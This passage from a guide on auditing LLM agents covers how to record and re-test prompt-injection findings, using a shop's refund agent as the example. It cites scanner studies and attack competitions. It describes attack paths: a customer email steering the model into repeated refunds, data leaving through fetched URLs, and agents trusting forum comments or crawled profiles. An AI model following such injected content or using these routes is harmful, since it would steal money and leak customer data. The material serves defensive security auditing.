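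Lv and colleagues tried Agent Audit on two real agents and confirmed three of its findings in Aider and none in Langflow. Many of the other findings were false alarms, such as dummy keys in test files. AgentLens, their own tool, found 8 vulnerabilities in Aider and 11 in Langflow. They had an interest in their tool doing better, but the contrast with the benchmark is a good reason to confirm a scanner's findings by running the agent. A scan takes about a second, so the shop can run one before every release, though a clean result doesn't replace an audit.

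### What others need in order to check the audit

A verdict without its conditions can't be repeated. The shop's entry for the refund might look like this:

```
Path:        customer email → model → issue_refund
Attacker:    anyone with one paid order
Effect:      up to 50 pounds per call, repeated up to the order's price
Code:        repository version, prompt template, tool definitions
Model:       exact version, reasoning setting, temperature
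Authority:   payment key that can refund any order
Guard:       amount limit in issue_refund; no ownership or repeat check
Success:     payment service receives a request for 50 pounds
Result:      1 of 100 wordings, each sent once
Differences: the copy's payment service moves no money
Not tested:  attachments, emails in other languages
```

The entry describes the payment key's rights but doesn't contain the key. It includes the 99 failures because one success in two attempts suggests a much higher success rate than one in a thousand. The last line prevents readers from mistaking an untested input for a safe one.

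Lv and colleagues generated their tests of Aider five times from the same map with the same model, and confirmed seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others. The number of runs therefore matters, and a second auditor who gets a slightly different count hasn't necessarily refuted the first.

Others also need the test emails, but publishing them could help an attacker. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. The shop could similarly describe its tests in the record and give the exact wording only to people who have to repeat them.

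The attacker line needs particular care. Of the 12 vulnerabilities from AgentLens with public CVE numbers, one lets a user's own request bypass a repository's checks, and another lets a user read files outside the workspace. On a developer's own laptop, that user may already have the right to do both. On a shared server, the same flaws could give one user access to another's files.

### When the record goes out of date

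The success rates no longer apply if the model changes. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable one, with the same tools and tasks. The shop would have to repeat the tests that depend on the model's behaviour, but the ownership check would still be missing. The record needs to include the model's exact version because a provider can update a model without changing the name the shop's program uses.

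Adding a tool to the agent requires a new map, even if the tool seems harmless. For example, a tool that fetches web pages gives order records and sales figures another way to leave the system, because the agent can include them in the addresses it requests.

A new credential can change a verdict even if the agent's code stays the same. For example, if someone put a cloud key in the container so that reports could include stock levels, the report path would lead to the shop's cloud account.

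New content can change who is able to write to the model, for example if the shop lets the agent search its website for answers. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe agents that treated customers' forum comments as company information because the comments were on the company's site. In another case, an attacker chose a username that put their profile at the address of a standard file, and the company's crawler then collected the profile on every run.

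Software can detect some of these changes. According to its README, *agent-audit* has a mode that compares each scan with a saved one and reports only new findings, and a rule that flags MCP tools changed since an earlier audit. But an update on the model provider's servers doesn't change the scanned files, so the shop also needs a fixed date for repeating the tests.

Repairs also make the record out of date. After the developer encodes the draft replies, the auditor has to retest the dashboard and both paths that ran through it. The old verdict should stay in the record with its date, so anyone investigating an earlier theft can see which paths were open at the time.
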